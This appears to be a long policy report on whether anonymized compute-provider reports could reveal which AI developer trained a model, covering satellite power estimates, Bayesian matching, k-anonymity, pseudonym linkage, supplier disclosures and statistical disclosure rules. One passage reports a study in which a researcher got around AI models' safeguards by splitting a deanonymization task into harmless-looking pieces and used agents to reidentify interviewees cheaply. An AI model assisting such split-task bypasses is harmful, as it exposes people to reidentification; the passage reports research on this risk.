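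Satellite images show what a company has built. Low-resolution images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are free and frequent, and detailed enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Once Epoch AI knows what a company's buildings look like, it can recognize others. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the area and matched the buildings to a known Amazon site in Indiana.

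To estimate power, the researchers buy sharper pictures, with 30 centimeters or less to a pixel, and count the cooling units. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and modern AI data centers produce so much of it that the equipment to remove it usually stands outside or on the roof. The estimate then proceeds as follows:

1. Identify the type of cooling unit and count the units and their fans.
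2. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. Epoch AI worked out these relationships from the specifications of hundreds of products.
3. Multiply by the number of units, then divide by an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting. This gives the IT power.
4. Work out which chips the owner was probably buying about three months before the building opened, and divide the IT power by the power that each chip needs.

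At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site stated a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 MW of cooling by standard industry conversions.

Most results are less exact. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice, and it gives each estimate of IT power an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it adjusted the model partly to fit the sites it used for comparison, so the model may be less accurate on new ones. Misidentifying the equipment can also distort an estimate. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers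 first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard building, which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, has no obvious fans outside.

Combining sources reduces the risk of a large mistake. For Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that Oracle runs for OpenAI, Epoch AI had six estimates of power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

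### Sites nobody has found and tenants nobody has named

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the database in November 2025 with 13 US sites, which together had about 15 percent of the AI chips delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, the institute estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the AI compute in operation, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. Many of the missing sites are small, and some are outside the US, where the database is less complete.

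Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many data centers below 100 MW, but a site that small could still support a large training run. A site with 80 MW of IT power and OpenAI's 2025 mix of H100s and Blackwells could hold the equivalent of about 75,000 H100s. At 40 percent efficiency, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than six weeks.

Even when the researchers know a building's size and owner, they often can't tell who is using the chips inside, because cloud companies and developers tend to keep the arrangement for a particular building secret. But some tenants are well known. In November 2025, Epoch AI listed the Indiana campus as "Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle" and forecast that the whole facility would pass 1 GW in January 2026. Anyone with a provider report from New Carlisle could therefore have identified Anthropic even if the report didn't name it.

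Job postings might identify other tenants. An advertisement for data-center staff in a particular county would connect a firm to that place, possibly before the site opened, but would be unlikely to include the number of the firm's chips there. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of postings from Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI does not include postings among the sources it describes as most useful for studying data centers, and there is little evidence so far on how much they reveal.

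### How firms divide their compute

Outsiders can estimate a developer's total compute much better than they can estimate how it divides the chips between training, experiments and serving users.

A firm's accounts partly show how it uses its compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and by estimate less than a third went to serving customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute budget, or roughly 900,000 H100e, on research and development. But these figures are averages over six months or a year, and "research and development" covers both the final training of a large model and the thousands of experiments that come before it.

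For Google and Meta, even the AI lab's total depends on a guess about how the parent company divides its chips between the lab and other uses. Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind gets 32 to 67 percent of its parent's working chips and that Meta's lab gets 33 to 80 percent of Meta's.

The size of a data center is also a poor guide to the size of a training run. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and announced that it would train frontier models there. The largest run it disclosed the following year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. A competitor who assumed that the run used the whole cluster would have overestimated its chip count threefold.

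Satellite images can show when a building is finished, but not when a training run inside it begins or ends. A provider report would contain those dates, which developers seldom publish.

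## How a coded report is matched to a firm

To identify the firm in a coded report, a reader lists the firms it could describe and gives each a starting probability. The reader then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to revise these probabilities for each attribute in the report, such as the chip type, number of chips, place and dates. For each firm, the reader estimates the likelihood, which is the chance that a report about that firm would show the attribute. The reader multiplies each firm's probability by its likelihood, then divides each result by the sum of all the results so that the probabilities add up to 100 percent.

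The list of candidate firms needs an entry for "someone else", because no outsider knows every company with a large cluster. Without that entry, the reader would always match the report to a listed firm, even if none of them fit well.

### Bits of uncertainty

Privacy researchers use bits to measure how uncertain a reader is about a subject's identity. Two equally likely candidates give one bit of uncertainty, and each doubling of the number of candidates adds another. With five equally likely firms, the uncertainty is log2(5), or about 2.32 bits.

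Candidates are seldom equally likely, though. Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, proposed using entropy, a measure from information theory, to take account of this:

H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + … + pn log2 pn)

Each p is the probability of one candidate, and H is the number of bits that an attacker still needs to identify the right one for certain. Serjantov and Danezis studied anonymous messaging, where the usual practice was to count the possible senders. One of their examples was a server that shuffles messages to hide who sent them and always holds a few back for the next batch. Anyone who has ever used the server might still have a message in it, so the candidate set grows without limit, even though nearly all the early users are very unlikely to be the sender.

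Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 give the five largest developers a combined 6.1 million H100e. OpenAI had 28 percent of that, Google DeepMind 26, Anthropic 19, Meta 16 and SpaceXAI 10. If a firm's chance of being behind a report is proportional to its capacity, the uncertainty about which firm it is comes to 2.24 bits, the same as for about 4.7 equally likely firms. These developers therefore have little anonymity because there are so few of them, and their differences in size reduce it only slightly further.

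For comparison, EFF, a digital-rights group, found that the line of text a web browser sends to describe its version and operating system carries about 10.5 bits of identifying information on average, so only one in 1,500 other users would have the same line. Singling out one of five developers takes less than a quarter as much information.

A figure in bits can still mislead because it doesn't show how likely the top candidate is. The survey *Technical Privacy Metrics* (2015) compares 20 equally likely candidates with a set of 101 in which one candidate has a probability of one half and the rest share the other half equally. Both sets have an entropy of 4.32 bits, but a reader who named any candidate in the first would be right 5 percent of the time, while one who named the leading candidate in the second would be right half the time. For a firm worried about exposure, the top candidate's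 probability is usually more useful.

### One report and two clues

Suppose a coded report from late 2025 describes a very large rental of Amazon's Trainium chips from an outside provider. The probabilities here are illustrative judgments, chosen to fit what was publicly known at the time. Each of the five developers starts at 18 percent and "someone else" at 10 percent.

| Candidate | Start | Likelihood of a very large outside rental | After the first clue | Likelihood of Trainium chips | After the second clue |
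|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18% | 0.90 | 45% | 0.05 | 8% |
| Anthropic | 18% | 0.90 | 45% | 0.60 | 91% |
| Google DeepMind | 18% | 0.05 | 3% | 0.02 | under 1% |
| Meta | 18% | 0.10 | 5% | 0.02 | under 1% |
| SpaceXAI | 18% | 0.02 | 1% | 0.02 | under 1% |
| Someone else | 10% | 0.05 | 1% | 0.10 | under 1% |
| Uncertainty | 2.56 bits | | 1.54 bits | | 0.49 bits |

The first clue is the size of the rental. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all their hardware, so a report about either would very probably show a large outside rental. The other three mainly used their own groups' hardware, though Meta gets a slightly higher likelihood because it had just begun to sign large cloud deals. For Anthropic, the product is 0.18 × 0.90 = 0.162. The products for all six candidates add up to 0.3596, so Anthropic's probability is 0.162 / 0.3596, or 45 percent.

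The second clue distinguishes between the two leading candidates. Anthropic was a very large Trainium user but also rented other chips, so its likelihood is 0.6 rather than close to 1. OpenAI's main known suppliers did not include Amazon. "Someone else" gets 0.1 because Amazon could have had a large, unreported Trainium customer. The resulting probability for Anthropic is 91 percent. A reader who named Anthropic on this evidence would have about a 9 percent chance of being wrong, which is probably too high for a newspaper but low enough for a competitor planning its next product launch.

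These likelihoods are rough, and two well-informed analysts could easily disagree about them. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the example | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 8% |
| The five developers start in proportion to their capacity | 88% | 11% |
| "Someone else" starts at 30% instead of 10% | 90% | 8% |
| Anthropic's likelihood for Trainium is 0.3 instead of 0.6 | 84% | 14% |
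| OpenAI's likelihood for Trainium is 0.3 instead of 0.05 | 66% | 33% |
| Both firms' likelihoods for Trainium are 0.6 | 50% | 50% |

The answer depends mostly on the ratio between the two leading candidates' likelihoods for the second clue, and hardly at all on the starting probabilities. At 12 to 1, Anthropic is nearly certain to be the match, while at 2 to 1 it is only the more likely of the two. If both firms were equally likely to rent Trainium, the clue would not help tell them apart.

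The same report would be harder to match to a firm in late 2026. OpenAI is now an Amazon customer too, so its likelihood of 0.05 for the Trainium clue may be much too low. Google and Meta also rent on a large scale, so the first clue favors OpenAI and Anthropic less strongly. If the likelihood of that clue rose to 0.5 for Google DeepMind and 0.7 for Meta, it would leave OpenAI and Anthropic at about 30 percent each instead of 45. The Trainium clue would still raise Anthropic to 88 percent if OpenAI's likelihood for it stayed at 0.05, but only to about 65 percent if OpenAI's likelihood rose to 0.3. New supply deals can therefore hide a developer better than any change to the form of the report.

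Readers can also become overconfident by counting the same evidence twice. Trainium is Amazon's own chip, so a report that listed both "Amazon" and "Trainium" would reveal little more than one that listed only Trainium. A reader who treated them as separate clues, each with the likelihoods in the table, would raise the probability that the firm is Anthropic from 91 to 99 percent.

### k-anonymity and the shortage of firms

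The best-known rule for preventing this kind of matching comes from medical data. In *k-anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20 and comparing it with supposedly anonymous health records of about 135,000 state employees. The records included those of the state's governor, William Weld, who lived in Cambridge. Six voters had his date of birth, three of those were men, and only one lived in his postcode. The reader of a compute report narrows the candidates in much the same way, from six to one in two steps.

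Sweeney's rule asks the data holder to identify the attributes that also appear in outside information, which she calls the quasi-identifier. A table is k-anonymous if every record shares its values for those attributes with at least k − 1 others. Data holders usually achieve this by making values less specific, for example by replacing a date of birth with a year or the postcode 02138 with 0213*, until enough people share the same entry. Anyone who then tries to match the table to a voter list finds at least k possible records and can't choose between them.

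Blurring works for patients because there are many other people of about the same age in the same area. Alder AI, the invented developer with 100,000 chips in Texas, shares its provider with only two other customers, each with 20,000 chips. To make the three records look alike, the provider would have to give the same range for all three, from 6 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. An authority couldn't tell from that range whether any run had exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

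Even if a provider accepts that loss, too few firms train at this scale to hide which one rented the chips. The provider could leave out the exact location, dates and chip type, and report only that someone in the United States rented enough chips for a run the size of Grok 4, but perhaps two or three developers would still fit. Blurring can only hide a record among similar existing records, and it can't add another company with 145,000 rented chips. A legal requirement of k = 5 for such runs would force the provider either to leave the records out or to mix them with much smaller jobs.

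The rule can also protect firms less than it appears to. Sweeney assumed that each record belongs to a different person, but many compute reports can describe the same developer. A table with eight matching rows would satisfy k = 8 even if all eight described one firm, so an authority that adopted the rule would need to count firms instead of records.

K-anonymity also does not always prevent attribute disclosure. In Sweeney's sample table, which satisfies k = 2, two records describe Black women born in 1965 in the same area, and both list hypertension. A neighbor who knew that one of these women was in the table would learn her diagnosis without knowing which row was hers. Similarly, if two coded reports described training runs that ended in April, a rival who knew that the two customers were OpenAI and Anthropic would learn that both companies' runs ended that month.

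### Why a lasting code is weaker than a single report

If a provider uses the code K-417 for Alder in every report, one confirmed match identifies Alder in all of them. Suppose that Alder publishes its accounts in October and a rival matches the spending in them to K-417's third quarter. The rival can then find the size and end date of every earlier run reported under that code, and can read each new report as it arrives. Storing the key that links codes to firms in a separate system doesn't prevent this, because the rival can make the match without the key.

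A series of reports also makes the first match easier. Suppose each quarterly report contains one weak clue that is twice as likely to appear if the customer is Anthropic as if it is OpenAI. If the two firms start out equally likely, one report raises the probability that the customer is Anthropic to 67 percent. Four independent clues of that strength raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. Real clues from successive quarters overlap, since a firm that rents from Amazon in March usually still does in June, so four reports would raise the probability somewhat less.

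Changing the code regularly may not prevent a match. Researchers have tested this defense on household electricity records, which suppliers often store under codes because hourly readings show when people are at home. In *Smart Metering De-Pseudonymization*, Jawurek, Johns and Rieck (2011) used hourly readings from 53 households over 221 days to train a classifier to recognize each household's habits, then looked for the same habits under a different code. The classifier linked households correctly 83 percent of the time. Neither coarser readings nor frequent code changes were an effective defense. Cretu, Rusu and de Montjoye (2024) reached a similar conclusion with newer machine-learning methods in *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust*.

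Jawurek and colleagues also looked for unusual days, such as a holiday, that an outsider could observe independently and match to a coded record. They showed that such days stood out but couldn't complete the match because they had no names for their 53 households. *De-pseudonymization of Smart Metering Data* (2018) describes an attack with named records. A simple algorithm matched coded readings from about 6,500 meters to the customers' bills and identified every customer.

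A reader could use developers' published accounts to match codes to firms. They would add up the chip-hours under each code for a quarter, multiply by a rental price, and compare the results with the compute spending each firm disclosed. The match would be much rougher than with electricity bills, because outsiders don't know the price each customer pays and a developer may rent from several providers. But the electricity researchers had to tell thousands of households apart, while a provider might have only two or three customers near frontier scale.

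Changing the codes would probably not hide large compute customers, because their size doesn't change much from one report to the next. Suppose Alder's provider gives its three customers new codes every quarter. In the first quarter the reports show 100,000, 20,000 and 20,000 chips, and in the second they show 135,000, 24,000 and 21,000. The customer with 135,000 is almost certainly Alder. Otherwise, Alder would have had to give up most of its chips while a much smaller firm acquired more than 110,000 in three months. The new codes do protect the two small customers, because a reader can't tell which of them grew to 24,000.

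A reader loses track of a large customer only when its situation changes abruptly, such as when it moves to another provider or a second customer grows to about the same size. But developers often announce a move to another provider, which would let the reader find the customer again.

Sweeney described a related problem that arises even without codes. Her example has two versions of the same patient table, each of which satisfies k = 2. One blurs some postcodes and the other blurs some birth years. Both list diagnoses, and a reader who joins the tables on diagnosis can single out two patients. A provider could make the same mistake by publishing a run's exact location in the spring and its exact size in the autumn, with the same start date in both. Sweeney's remedy is to base each new release on the earlier ones and never give a value more precisely than before, so a provider's first report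 would limit the detail of all later ones.

### The falling cost of looking for clues

This matching takes work, and for a long time that gave some protection. AI agents have made it much easier. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) tested them in December 2025 on interviews that Anthropic had just published with some identifying details removed. In 125 of the interviews, scientists described how they used AI in their research.

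Li had a language model pick out the interviews that mentioned published work, which left 24. An AI agent with web search then looked for publications that matched each description and rated its confidence in each match. It rated seven matches "very high", and Li confirmed six by hand. Some were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee. The seventh project was probably still under review, so that interviewee may become identifiable once the paper appears. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redactions were a courtesy, not a privacy safeguard.

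Li matched six of the 24 interviews attempted, which is a quarter of those but under 5 percent of the full 125. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on 33 of the scientists in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* and identified nine, with two wrong answers, at $1 to $4 each. Like Li, they had to judge the matches by hand. They argued that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly reduce the cost. In a larger test, they matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, and tuned the system so that 90 percent of its answers were right. It found 68 percent of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and still found 55 percent among 89,000.

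A scientist's interview contains far more distinctive detail than a compute report, so these rates don't carry over directly to firms. There is some evidence on companies, and it depends heavily on whether the record consists of text or numbers:

- Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, used standard software to replace names, dates and figures in companies' earnings calls with placeholders. A small language model could still name 67 percent of the firms. After the same model had rewritten the calls to hide the company, its success rate fell to 9 percent, but the text had become less useful for predicting credit downgrades.
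- Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, removed names from company news and asked models to choose among four firms in the same sector. Commercial models were right 62 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for a guess based only on how much news each firm usually gets. One open model managed just 32 percent.
- *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tested numerical stock-market data with both the company and the date hidden. Attackers recovered the two together in at most 1.5 percent of cases.

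The stock-market result offers only limited reassurance about provider reports, even though they too are mostly numbers. The attackers in that test had to work out the date as well as the company, whereas a provider report states its dates. The reader of a frontier-scale report also has only a few firms to choose from.

Cheap searching probably changes little for those few firms, since rivals and research institutes already follow their chips closely. It matters more for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which dozens of companies could have done. Few people would have paid an analyst to search the permits, job postings and supply deals of fifty mid-sized developers. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, an agent could make a first pass over all fifty for $50 to $200.

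## What happened when suppliers withheld a customer's name

Suppliers of AI chips and data-center capacity already publish records that resemble coded reports. US accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when one customer brings in 10 percent or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer, so filings often refer to "Customer A" or "Customer B". Chief executives also announce large orders without naming the buyer. Investors then try to identify the buyer, and sometimes the supplier later names it.

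Broadcom, Nvidia and CoreWeave have all withheld the names of large AI customers since early 2025. These cases can't show how often guesses about a customer's identity are right, because only those that drew attention from reporters and investors are known, and because the suppliers chose which names to reveal. The disclosures also contained less than a provider report would, giving order sizes or shares of revenue but not the location of a cluster or the dates of a training run.

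### Broadcom's $10 billion customer

In September 2025, Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip designer Broadcom, told investors that a new customer, which he did not name, had ordered more than $10 billion of AI racks. Tan called the customer a former "prospect" for XPUs, Broadcom's term for custom AI chips. Broadcom planned to deliver the racks in the quarter ending in early August 2026.

Most observers thought Broadcom's unnamed $10 billion customer was OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI widely thought to be Broadcom's mystery $10 billion custom AI processor* gives timing as the main reason. A customer that received its racks in June or July 2026 could have them running that fall, and the press expected OpenAI to deploy its first custom chip, developed with Broadcom, between late 2026 and early 2027. DigiTimes, a technology newspaper, also named OpenAI, citing unnamed insiders.

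On October 13, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would design its own chips and deploy 10 gigawatts of them with Broadcom. The same day, Charlie Kawwas, the head of Broadcom's chip business, denied on television alongside OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that OpenAI was the $10 billion customer, according to Newsio's *Broadcom's chip president says mystery $10 billion customer isn't OpenAI* (2025). Invezz (2025) quotes Kawwas as saying he would love such an order from Brockman, "but he hasn't given me that PO yet". Readers had correctly inferred that OpenAI was working with Broadcom, but it had not placed this order, even though the announcement seemed to confirm that it had.

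A week later, Mizuho analyst Vijay Rakesh, who had just been to an industry conference, wrote that Anthropic was "potentially now customer number 4" and OpenAI number five, according to Investing.com's *Anthropic adds another tailwind for Broadcom's soaring AI story* (2025). *Mizuho Sees Anthropic as Broadcom's (AVGO) Fourth Hyperscale ASIC Partner, Raises Target* (Ahmed, 2025) quotes Mizuho as counting five likely customers for Broadcom's custom chips out of about seven possible ones. Analysts believed the first three were Google, Meta and ByteDance, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom's $10B Mystery Customer Underscores Ballooning AI Investments*. That left about four candidates for the mystery order, or three after Kawwas ruled out OpenAI.

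Broadcom usually keeps its major clients secret, as TrendForce's *Anthropic Emerges as Broadcom's Mega-Client; Margin Challenges Ahead* (2025) notes, but on December 11 Tan confirmed that the customer was Anthropic. CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* reports that the order was for racks of Ironwood, then Google's latest TPU, and that Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion worth. Tan also mentioned a fifth customer, with a $1 billion order, and declined to say whether that customer was OpenAI.

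The type of chip probably accounts for much of the error. Readers took a "custom chip" to be one the buyer had designed for itself, and OpenAI was developing such a chip. But Broadcom also helps Google make its TPUs, and Anthropic was buying Google's design. Other AI companies had been using TPUs through Google's cloud, so few readers seem to have considered that a developer might buy whole racks of them from Broadcom. The price also made Anthropic seem less likely, since $10 billion was more than the company reportedly spent on cloud compute in all of 2025. In the matching method, readers had given Anthropic too low a likelihood, which more careful arithmetic would not have corrected.

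Anthropic went unidentified for about fourteen weeks, even though only about four firms were plausible, because a better-known company seemed to fit the clues better. Kawwas's denial reduced that protection. If readers had given OpenAI a probability of 70 percent and Anthropic 10 percent, ruling out OpenAI would by itself have raised Anthropic's probability to 33 percent.

### The cost of a wrong guess

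Tom's Hardware cautioned that nobody had confirmed the buyer but still worked out what the order would mean for OpenAI. At an assumed $5,000 to $10,000 per chip, OpenAI would get one to two million chips. The order would also move it toward its own infrastructure and give it leverage in price negotiations with Nvidia and AMD. A competitor who relied on this analysis would have overestimated OpenAI's future supply and underestimated Anthropic's.

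There is little sign that the mistake hurt OpenAI, and a huge order may have made it look stronger. Guesses can also affect companies outside the deal. According to TipRanks, Mizuho identified the customer as Anthropic and told investors that this was potentially negative for Marvell, another designer of custom chips. Mizuho was right, but investors could have sold Marvell's shares just as readily because of a wrong guess.

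False attribution could do much more harm with a compute report, which might describe something worse than a purchase. Suppose a leaked report shows a training run that the developer failed to declare to the authority, and newspapers name the wrong one of two candidates. The accused firm might have to clear itself by showing what its chips were doing at the time, which is the information the code was supposed to protect. If it succeeded, it would also expose the other firm.

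Suspicion about OpenAI was easier to resolve because its supplier commented publicly. An authority with a duty of confidentiality might not be able to do the same. Even if it could, denying every wrong guess would mean that its silence confirmed the right one. Refusing all comment from the start would probably be better, but an innocent firm could then remain under suspicion for a long time.

### Nvidia's direct customers

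Nvidia reported that two customers it declined to name, "Customer A" and "Customer B", accounted for 23 and 16 percent of its revenue in the quarter to July 27, 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Two mystery customers alone were responsible for nearly 40% of Nvidia's quarterly*, put total revenue at $46.7 billion, so the two customers paid about $10.8 billion and $7.5 billion.

The mystery customers looked like cloud giants such as Microsoft or Amazon. Nvidia's chief financial officer had said that cloud providers accounted for half of data-center revenue, and an investment analyst told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the customers had "bountiful cash on hand" and would spend lavishly on data centers over the next few years. That description fits a cloud giant much better than a company that assembles servers.

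But A and B were what Nvidia calls direct customers. RCR Wireless' *Nvidia says two customers represented 39% of revenue in Q2* quotes the filing, which defines these as customers that buy from Nvidia itself, such as the server makers, distributors and system integrators that build the chips into working machines. Nvidia listed cloud providers among its indirect customers, which buy through the direct ones. The 23 percent and the "half" therefore count many of the same chips at different points in the supply chain. A chip that Microsoft bought inside a manufacturer's server would count toward both the manufacturer's share of revenue and the half that came from cloud providers.

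An invented example shows why the two levels don't line up. Three cloud companies buy $12 billion of Nvidia chips through two server makers:

| | Through server maker A | Through server maker B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company X | $3 billion | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Cloud company Y | $4 billion | none | $4 billion |
| Cloud company Z | none | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Sales in Nvidia's accounts | $7 billion | $5 billion | $12 billion |

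Nvidia's accounts would show one customer at $7 billion and another at $5 billion, and a reader could not calculate the three real figures from those two. A reader who assumed the two customers were the two largest cloud companies would overestimate X's and Y's purchases by $1 billion each and overlook Z entirely.

Naming a cloud giant may still be correct. The 2025 filing acknowledged that some customers buy directly from Nvidia and complete the build themselves or hire an integrator. *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, a section of Nvidia's next annual report, adds cloud providers and AI model makers to the examples of direct customers. In that report, for the year to January 25, 2026, two unnamed direct customers made up 22 and 14 percent of revenue, or about $47.5 billion and $30.2 billion. Either could be a cloud company. Nvidia still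 withholds these customers' names, and EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* describes another unnamed buyer in the quarter to July 26, 2026.

Intermediaries can also obscure where chips are. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2025, according to RCR Wireless, but that does not mean the same share of its chips went there. In its later annual report, Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer is headquartered, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere.

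### A description in place of a name

In a more revealing passage of the same annual report, Nvidia estimates that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, while Anthropic calls itself an AI safety and research company.

Epoch AI inferred that the phrase meant OpenAI. Nvidia has not named the company, but the inference is very likely correct, since OpenAI rents mainly Nvidia chips and had the largest fleet of any developer at the end of 2025. A few pages later in the report, Nvidia names OpenAI as a company in which it was negotiating an investment, so it had no general policy of leaving OpenAI out.

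Recognizing OpenAI here reveals hardly anything new about it, because Nvidia gave no percentage, number of chips or list of cloud providers. But similar wording in compute reports could identify a customer. Egan and Heim's scheme would have providers note the broad purpose of a customer's work, and a provider that copied even a few words of this from the customer's website could reveal the name.

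Nvidia also had to estimate the company's contribution, because it can't see exactly who ends up using its chips. It says its figures for indirect customers come from purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources.

### CoreWeave's names and letters

The cloud company CoreWeave has named some large customers and withheld the names of others, occasionally in the same document. When it filed to go public in March 2025, it disclosed that Microsoft had provided 62 percent of its 2024 revenue and an unnamed company another 15 percent. *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO* (Garfinkle, 2025) gives that year's revenue as $1.92 billion, so the unnamed customer paid about $288 million. The filing listed Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Cohere and Mistral as other customers, without giving their shares of revenue. Nvidia, Meta and IBM are more likely to have paid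 that much than Cohere or Mistral, which are much smaller, but the customer may not have been on the list. A year later, CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* still gave only a combined figure, 77 percent, for the top two customers of 2024.

CoreWeave's annual report names Microsoft as the source of 67 percent of revenue in 2025 and says that no other customer reached 10 percent. CoreWeave also publishes a table that replaces customers' names with letters. In Bakshi Finance's reproduction of the table, Customer A accounted for 35 percent of revenue in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 67 percent in 2025. The last two figures match Microsoft's, which identifies Customer A as Microsoft. The table therefore also reveals that Microsoft accounted for 35 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2023, or about $80 million.

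CoreWeave's latest quarterly report, filed on November 12, 2026, is harder to decode. Its customer table again uses letters, but Sean (2026), in *Customer Concentration, Explained*, points to a warning beneath the table that the letters may stand for different customers than in an earlier period. Sean therefore does not assume that the Customer A that provided 67 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 is the same company as the Customer A that provided 24 percent a year later.

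The percentages give a different impression when converted into dollars. The figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from subtracting the second and third quarters from the nine-month totals, which assumes that each letter referred to the same customer in the last two filings.

| Quarter | CoreWeave's revenue | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1,365 million | $915 million (67%) | under 10% |
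| January to March 2026 | $2,078 million | about $940 million (45%) | about $390 million (19%) |
| April to June 2026 | $2,575 million | $927 million (36%) | $670 million (26%) |
| July to September 2026 | $3,661 million | $879 million (24%) | $1,098 million (30%) |

Customer A in the first row must be Microsoft. Its $915 million was about 18 percent of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, and only Microsoft reached 10 percent that year. In the later rows, Customer A keeps paying roughly $0.9 billion a quarter, as a company with long-term contracts would. Its share fell because CoreWeave's other business grew. So Customer A is probably still Microsoft, despite the warning about the letters.

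Customer B's identity is less certain. CoreWeave said in its annual report that it expected OpenAI and Meta to become significant customers. Bakshi Finance puts OpenAI's total commitments at up to $18.4 billion through 2031. Meta's $14.2 billion contract would bring in only about $0.6 billion a quarter, well below the $1.1 billion that Customer B paid this summer, so OpenAI is the better guess. However, CoreWeave wrote that Meta "initially" committed to the $14.2 billion, so Meta may have ordered more since. The guess is based on a contract size and a plausible timetable, much like the one that wrongly linked OpenAI to Broadcom's order.

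Even a correct name may not identify the developer. Microsoft rents chips from CoreWeave and in turn rents capacity to OpenAI, so CoreWeave's accounts can't show whose models ran on those chips. CoreWeave also doesn't name the three suppliers that made up 23, 20 and 17 percent of its purchases in 2025. All of its GPUs come from Nvidia, but some of these suppliers may be server makers. A chip could pass from Nvidia to a server maker, then to CoreWeave, Microsoft and finally OpenAI, with each company recording only its own customer.

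A provider report would have the same gap if it covered only the company that signed the contract. The developer's name would stay out of the record, but the authority wouldn't learn who was training the model. To find out, it would have to require every intermediary to report its own customers, and using an intermediary would then no longer conceal the developer. Other readers could also identify the developer unless the intermediary served several that could have used the chips.

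## When totals and added noise hide a firm and when they do not

An authority could publish totals over several firms instead of each firm's record. Statistical offices have done this with business data for decades. They test each total first, because a total over only a few firms can reveal one firm's figure to a reader who knows enough about the others. A single total for the five largest AI developers would pass these tests easily, but most breakdowns of it would fail.

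### Three tests for a total

sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter for statistical offices, describes the usual tests. The simplest sets a minimum number of contributors, normally three. If a total has one contributor, it is simply that firm's figure. If it has two, each can subtract its own figure and get the other's exactly. As with k-anonymity, the office has to count companies rather than records.

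A total from three or more contributors offers little protection if one is far larger than the rest. Suppose Anthropic's campus in Indiana has 470,000 H100e and several small developers in the state have 20,000 between them. The state total of 490,000 would be within about 4 percent of Anthropic's figure, so a reader could estimate that figure without knowing who the other developers were.

The dominance rule catches such cases. An office chooses two numbers, n and k, and withholds a total if the n largest contributors make up more than k percent of it. Some offices set n at 1, and the rule then misses some totals that let one contributor closely estimate another's figure. In an example from sdcTools, the total is 100,000 and the two largest contributors have 50,000 and 49,000. With a limit of 90 percent, the rule allows the total to be published because the largest contributor has half of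 it. But the second-largest can subtract its own 49,000 and conclude that the largest has at most 51,000, which is 2 percent above the true figure.

The p% rule, which the handbook recommends, is based on this calculation. Let X be the total, x1 the largest firm's figure and x2 the second-largest's. The second-largest firm knows x2, so it can use X − x2 as an estimate of x1. The estimate is too high by X − x1 − x2, the combined figure for everyone else. An office withholds the total if this remainder is less than p percent of the largest firm's figure:

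X − x1 − x2 < (p / 100) × x1

The rule treats the second-largest firm as the intruder because no other single contributor can estimate another's figure with a smaller percentage error. A smaller firm has less to subtract from the total, so its estimate of the largest firm's figure is further off. The largest firm's estimate of the second-largest firm's figure would be off by the same amount, but that amount is a bigger share of a smaller figure. A total that protects the largest firm from the second-largest therefore protects every contributor from every other, as long as none knows more than its own figure.

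sdcTools considers it essential that offices keep their value of p secret, since a reader who knew it could work out narrower limits for the figures they withhold. The calculations below use p = 15 as an illustration.

### One total for five developers

According to Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, the five largest developers had a total of 6.13 million H100e, and the two largest, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, held 54 percent of it. Under the handbook's formula for converting the p% rule into a dominance rule, p = 15 corresponds to a limit of about 87 percent on the combined share of the two largest firms. Their share is below that limit, so the total passes the dominance rule.

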